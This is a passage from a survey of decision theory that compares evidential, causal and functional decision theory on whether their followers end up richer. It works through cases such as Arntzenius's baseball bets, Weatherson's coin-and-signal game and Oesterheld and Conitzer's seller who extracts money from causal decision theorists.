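This problem seems fair. The boxes hold the same amounts for everyone, so it meets Wells's condition of equal opportunities. Nobody has to predict what the person will do. They only have to work out what X recommends, which must be possible if people can follow X. Adding an exception to X for this problem doesn't help, because the same method produces a new problem for the amended rule.

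A defender of X could reply that its followers did as well as they could, because if X had recommended the opaque box, the box would have been empty. Skalse finds this plausible but awkward, because a follower of the rival rule who takes the full opaque box also seems to choose well. What is rational would then depend on which rule a person already follows. The defender could instead say that the two people face different problems because they expect to act differently, as Ahmed said of Eva and Casey. But, as in that case, this would threaten the original comparison in Newcomb's problem.

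Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proves a related result about a person who is never completely certain what she will do. She must choose one of several boxes, say ten. A predictor who knows everything she knows works out how likely she thinks she is to take each one. He puts a prize in the first box to which she gives a probability of 10% or less, and there must be one because the probabilities add up to 100%. She can work out where the prize is, yet she must think it at least 90% likely that she will take an empty box. If she were confident of taking the full one, the prize would be somewhere else. Hoang concludes that, at most, a decision rule can lead people to the best choice often but not always.

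These problems are contrived, but less contrived ones also reverse the ranking of EDT and CDT.

### Betting on baseball

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) answers the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument with a case in which evidentialists end up poorer. Mary bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and knows that the Yankees win 90% of them. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor of both her choices and the games tells her whether she will win.

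The forum post *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds* lays out the payoffs in a way that makes EDT's advice easy to see.

| | She wins her bet | She loses her bet |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | +$2 | −$1 |

The predictor's announcement tells Mary which column she is in. The Red Sox bet is better in both, so under EDT she always makes it. A causalist can't use these columns as states, because which team she backs helps determine whether she wins. Her states are the results of the games:

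U(Yankees) = 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70

U(Red Sox) = 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

She always backs the Yankees and earns an average of $0.70 a game, while Mary loses $0.70.

Arntzenius assumes that the causalist has no opinion about which bet she will make. This assumption matters because if she expected to back the Yankees and heard that she would lose, she could infer that the Red Sox would win, and then she should switch according to CDT.

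Ahmed and Price raised two objections to the case in 2012. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, they found it odd that someone could predict whether a bet will win, and odd that the argument applies only to long-run tendencies. Wells also thinks the argument fails, calling it "ingenious" but "subtly unsound".

The second objection has some force, as the results of 100 games show.

| | Told she will win | Told she will lose | Average |
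|---|---|---|---|
| Evidentialist | 10 games, +$2 each | 90 games, −$1 each | −$0.70 |
| Causalist | 90 games, +$1 each | 10 games, −$2 each | +$0.70 |

After either announcement, the evidentialist does $1 better than a causalist who has heard the same thing. She is poorer overall because she hears bad news nine times as often. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers do better by a fixed amount in each row of the table but worse on average, and evidentialists tell them that the average is what counts.

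Schwarz reports Ahmed's answer, which is that a result counts as foreseeable only if the chooser can predict it from the evidence she has when she chooses. Mary has heard the announcement, and given it, the Red Sox bet has the better expected return. A two-boxer has no such evidence about the opaque box. Schwarz accepts that Mary does not foreseeably do worse in this sense, but he thinks that judging rules by this standard already assumes EDT.

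### A game of coins and signals

Weatherson constructed another case in which evidentialists end up poorer. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and then publicly plays Up or Down. A demon who can't see the coin guesses how it landed, and he wants to be right. The player's payoffs, in units of value, are:

| Coin and play | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
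| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Before the game, the demon predicts what she would play after heads and what she would play after tails, and he is almost never wrong. If he predicts different plays, he can infer from her play how the coin landed. If he predicts the same play for both, or if she makes a play he did not predict, he guesses by tossing a coin of his own.

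After heads, everyone plays Up, since its worst result, 40, is better than Down's best, 0. The demon knows this. After tails, the player's expected payoff depends on what the demon predicted she would play in that case.

| After tails | Demon expected Up | Demon expected Down |
|---|---|---|
| She plays Up | 34 | 40 |
| She plays Down | 22 | 44 |

If he expected Up, he guesses at random, so Up is worth the average of 40 and 28 to her, and Down is worth the average of 0 and 44. If he expected Down, Up makes him wrongly guess heads, and she gets 40. Down makes him correctly guess tails, and she gets 44.

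An evidentialist assumes that he foresaw whatever she does, so she compares 34 with 44 and plays Down. Her average over the whole game is (40 + 44) ÷ 2 = 42.

### Several causal theories

A causalist's choice after tails depends on which version of CDT she follows. On every version, she should take an act that is better whatever the demon predicted, if there is one, but here each act, Up or Down, is better only if he predicted it.

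Causalists developed some of these versions for cases in which ordinary CDT's recommendations seem unstable. In an example Arntzenius takes from the philosopher Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he survives and −100 if he dies. He thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, so under CDT pressing is worth 8.9 and not pressing is worth 0. But he also thinks that 90% of people who would press such a button are psychopaths, so once he has decided to press it, pressing is worth −89. Arntzenius proposes that Johnny should deliberate until his confidence that he will press stops changing. It settles at about 10%, where pressing and not pressing look equally good to him. On this view, decision theory assesses how confident a person should be about what she will do, instead of assessing her acts. Arntzenius admits that this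 is odd.

Weatherson sorts the causal theories into four groups by their advice in cases like the one after tails:

- Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson agree with EDT here. They compare 34 with 44 and recommend Down.
- Gallow, Barnett, Abelard Podgorski and Ralph Wedgwood add up each row. Up totals 74 and Down totals 66, so they recommend Up. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, designed his theory to stay as close as possible to CDT while handling Egan's cases.
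- Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco permit either act.
- For Joyce, the answer depends on how likely she thinks each act is when she starts deliberating. Up looks better at first if she thinks it more than 25% likely that the demon expected it.

Adding up the rows favors Up, as does the measure of wealth created that Chloe reached at the end of Gallow's dialogue. Given an accurate prediction, Up earns 12 more than the alternative would have (34 − 22), while Down earns only 4 more (44 − 40).

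So a follower of Gallow's theory plays Up after heads and after tails. The demon expects this and always guesses at random, so she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127.

| | After heads | After tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of EDT | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Follower of Gallow's theory | 220 | 34 | 127 |

The evidentialist does better than the other agent after tails, the only case in which they act differently. She does worse after heads, when both play Up, because playing Down after tails lets the demon read her signal.

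The payoff of 400 can be replaced with any x above zero without changing either player's behaviour, because everyone still plays Up after heads and x can't affect anyone's payoff after tails. The average for Gallow's theory then becomes (108 + x) ÷ 4, which equals 42 when x is 60. If x is 50, Gallow's follower averages 39.5 and the evidentialist is richer.

Which rule wins therefore depends on a number that is irrelevant to the only choice on which they differ. Weatherson explains that both EDT and Gallow's theory evaluate an act by what may still happen from that point on, while a comparison of riches measures which theory a person would have done best to adopt at the start. He concludes that evidentialists can't coherently use the argument from riches, because they reject that standard when they decide what to do after tails. He leaves open whether theories that evaluate whole plans or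 procedures, as FDT does, can use it.

An evidentialist might again restrict the argument to people who have the same evidence. Among players who have seen tails, those who play Down average 10 more than those who play Up. This defends her view in the same way as in the baseball case, and has the same drawback.

### A seller who profits from causalists

Causalists also face a problem, described in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not choose, and her predictions are 75% accurate.

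Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities the buyer gives to her having expected him to choose the first or the second box, and p₀ the probability that she expected him to buy nothing. Then:

Pr(money in first box) = p₀ + p₂

Pr(money in second box) = p₀ + p₁

These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. Under CDT, buying that box has an expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. But whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the money, so on average he gets 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. An evidentialist avoids this loss by buying neither box.

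The usual causalist defence is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer can say that the million was never available to her. The buyer, however, could have walked away without losing anything, and he will regret the purchase as soon as he makes it, because he can then infer from his own choice that the box is probably empty. He can truthfully reply that a profitable purchase was available, since at least one box certainly contained $3, but he had no way of finding it.

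The seller can even make the buyer's loss certain. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows he will follow CDT on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25, so he pays, although he could refuse both offers for free. Like Eva, who pays a fee to avoid seeing the light in Newcomb Coin Toss, he pays because he expects to do worse if he follows his own rule later.

The seller doesn't have to be very good at predicting causalists, though they could deny that anyone is good enough. Suppose her guess about which box he will buy is right 55% of the time, and she puts $2.10 in the other box. He thinks at least one box is worth $1.05, but the box he buys is worth about $0.95 on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million.

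The buyer could defeat the original scheme by tossing a coin to choose a box. But CDT never requires him to toss it, since he has reason to do so only if the boxes look equally good. The seller could also watch him and empty both boxes if he tossed a coin. Jeffrey's requirement that an act be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once he has decided on it, doesn't help either. If he decides on one box, the other looks better, and if he decides to buy nothing, both boxes look worth buying.

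Oesterheld and Conitzer think a more promising repair is to let the buyer use several sets of probabilities and judge each act by the set that makes it look worst. For each box, at least one set makes it probably empty, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better by $1,000 under every set. This repair would keep the causalist's main commitment but would give up the idea that a rational person always maximizes a single expected value.

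### The ostrich

In 1981 Lewis accused EDT of "managing the news" and said it "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they don't think one-boxing proves that EDT manages the news, because FDT and Meacham's cohesive decision theory also recommend one-boxing, and neither does so on the grounds that it would be good news. So they use the case of John, the captive who can pay $1 after a red flash to make any later flash red too, though a coin has already settled whether he will be tortured.

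Counting flashes shows what his dollar buys. Suppose 1,000 captives would pay and 1,000 wouldn't, and that half of each group will be tortured.

| | Captives who don't pay | Captives who pay |
|---|---|---|
| Red flashes seen by those who will be tortured | 900 | 945 |
| Red flashes seen by those who will go free | 100 | 145 |
| Share of red flashes that precede torture | 90% | 86.7% |

Paying adds 45 red flashes to each of the first two rows, which makes a red flash less bad news but saves no one. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company that warns people of coming migraines to also send some false warnings, so that each warning is less alarming.

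One of several evidentialist replies is to count captives instead of flashes. In both groups, 495 of those who will be tortured and 95 of those who will go free see red at least once, so the chance of torture is 83.9% whether or not John pays, and under EDT he should keep his dollar. Some philosophers think a person in John's position should reason this way. But Isaacs and Levinstein can block the reply by making one of the two flashes bright and the other dim, in random order. Each captive then sees exactly one dim flash, and among captives whose dim flash is red, the figures are again 90% and 86.7%.

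The case doesn't depend on John's memory loss, since it can be restated with twins who are sure to make the same choice. The tickle defence doesn't help EDT, because John's choice is evidence about what he did in the other round, and no feeling he notices beforehand can replace that evidence. Requiring ratifiable acts would probably change EDT's advice, though Isaacs and Levinstein distrust that requirement because it sometimes forbids every option. Ahmed would reserve the word "ostrich" for people who manipulate their beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, which EDT doesn't recommend. His point about the word is reasonable, but John still pays and gets nothing in return.

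The case doesn't favour CDT over FDT, though, and a causalist who cites it still has to deal with the seller.

### Choosing and weighting the problems

Since no rule wins everywhere, a defender of the population standard might average over many problems, weighting each by how often people face it. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument informally when they cite FDT's winnings in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Parfit's hitchhiker. But they chose those problems themselves, and a critic could use Skalse's recipe to add one where FDT loses.

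Weighting cases by how often they occur would be less arbitrary than using a list of philosophers' favourites. Most of the weight would go to ordinary decisions, in which EDT and CDT usually agree. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes the exchange of counterexamples as a stalemate and looks for a difference in ordinary situations. He argues that EDT can't represent cases in which it is clearly best to do something that won't influence the outcome one wants. However, his objection is about whether EDT captures good reasoning, not how much its followers earn.

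The remaining weight would go to rare problems, where the size of the prizes matters as much as the frequency. With a 90% reliable predictor, one-boxing is worth $799,000 more than two-boxing on average. In the baseball case, the causalist gains $1.40 a game over the evidentialist. EDT would therefore earn more overall unless people faced more than 570,000 such bets for every Newcomb problem. If the bets were in thousands of dollars, 571 per Newcomb problem would be enough for CDT to earn more.

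Even a decision as common as voting may not clearly count for or against a decision rule. Hoang describes a self-interested voter who thinks her own vote has a negligible effect but takes it as evidence that people like her, who support the same candidate, will vote too. If she reasons like a one-boxer, she votes. Neal's conscientious liberal reasons the same way but stays home, because most of the people who decide as she does support the other side. We would need to know how common each kind of voter is to tell how evidentialists fare in elections.

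How often people face each problem also depends on which rules they follow. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that someone might dismiss Newcomb's problem because she will almost certainly never face it. Their own problem is harder to dismiss, because a seller who knows her customers follow CDT has a reason to create it. Evidentialists likewise give others a reason to send letters like the one about termites. If a government made everyone follow EDT, sellers would stop offering the boxes and might start writing letters. Weights taken from the present population would then be wrong for the population the policy created.

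A policy-maker could try to forecast these changes and set the weights for her own population. Sjölander's measure is meant for this sort of problem, which has an answer if the forecast is good. Decision theorists usually want a more general answer. Greene wants to test decision theories as a pharmacist tests drugs, but says that a pharmacist is concerned with a disease as it actually exists, while a decision theorist is concerned with success across possible worlds. But possible worlds have no frequencies to use as weights, and evidentialists are rich in some of them and poor in others.

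Even if everyone agreed on the weights, they would be of little use to someone who already knows which problem she faces. Suppose a survey of coin-and-signal games found that x is usually 50. EDT would then do better on average than Gallow's theory, whereas Gallow's would do better if x were usually 400. But a player who has just seen the coin land tails can no longer win x, so she has no reason to base her choice between Up and Down on the survey.
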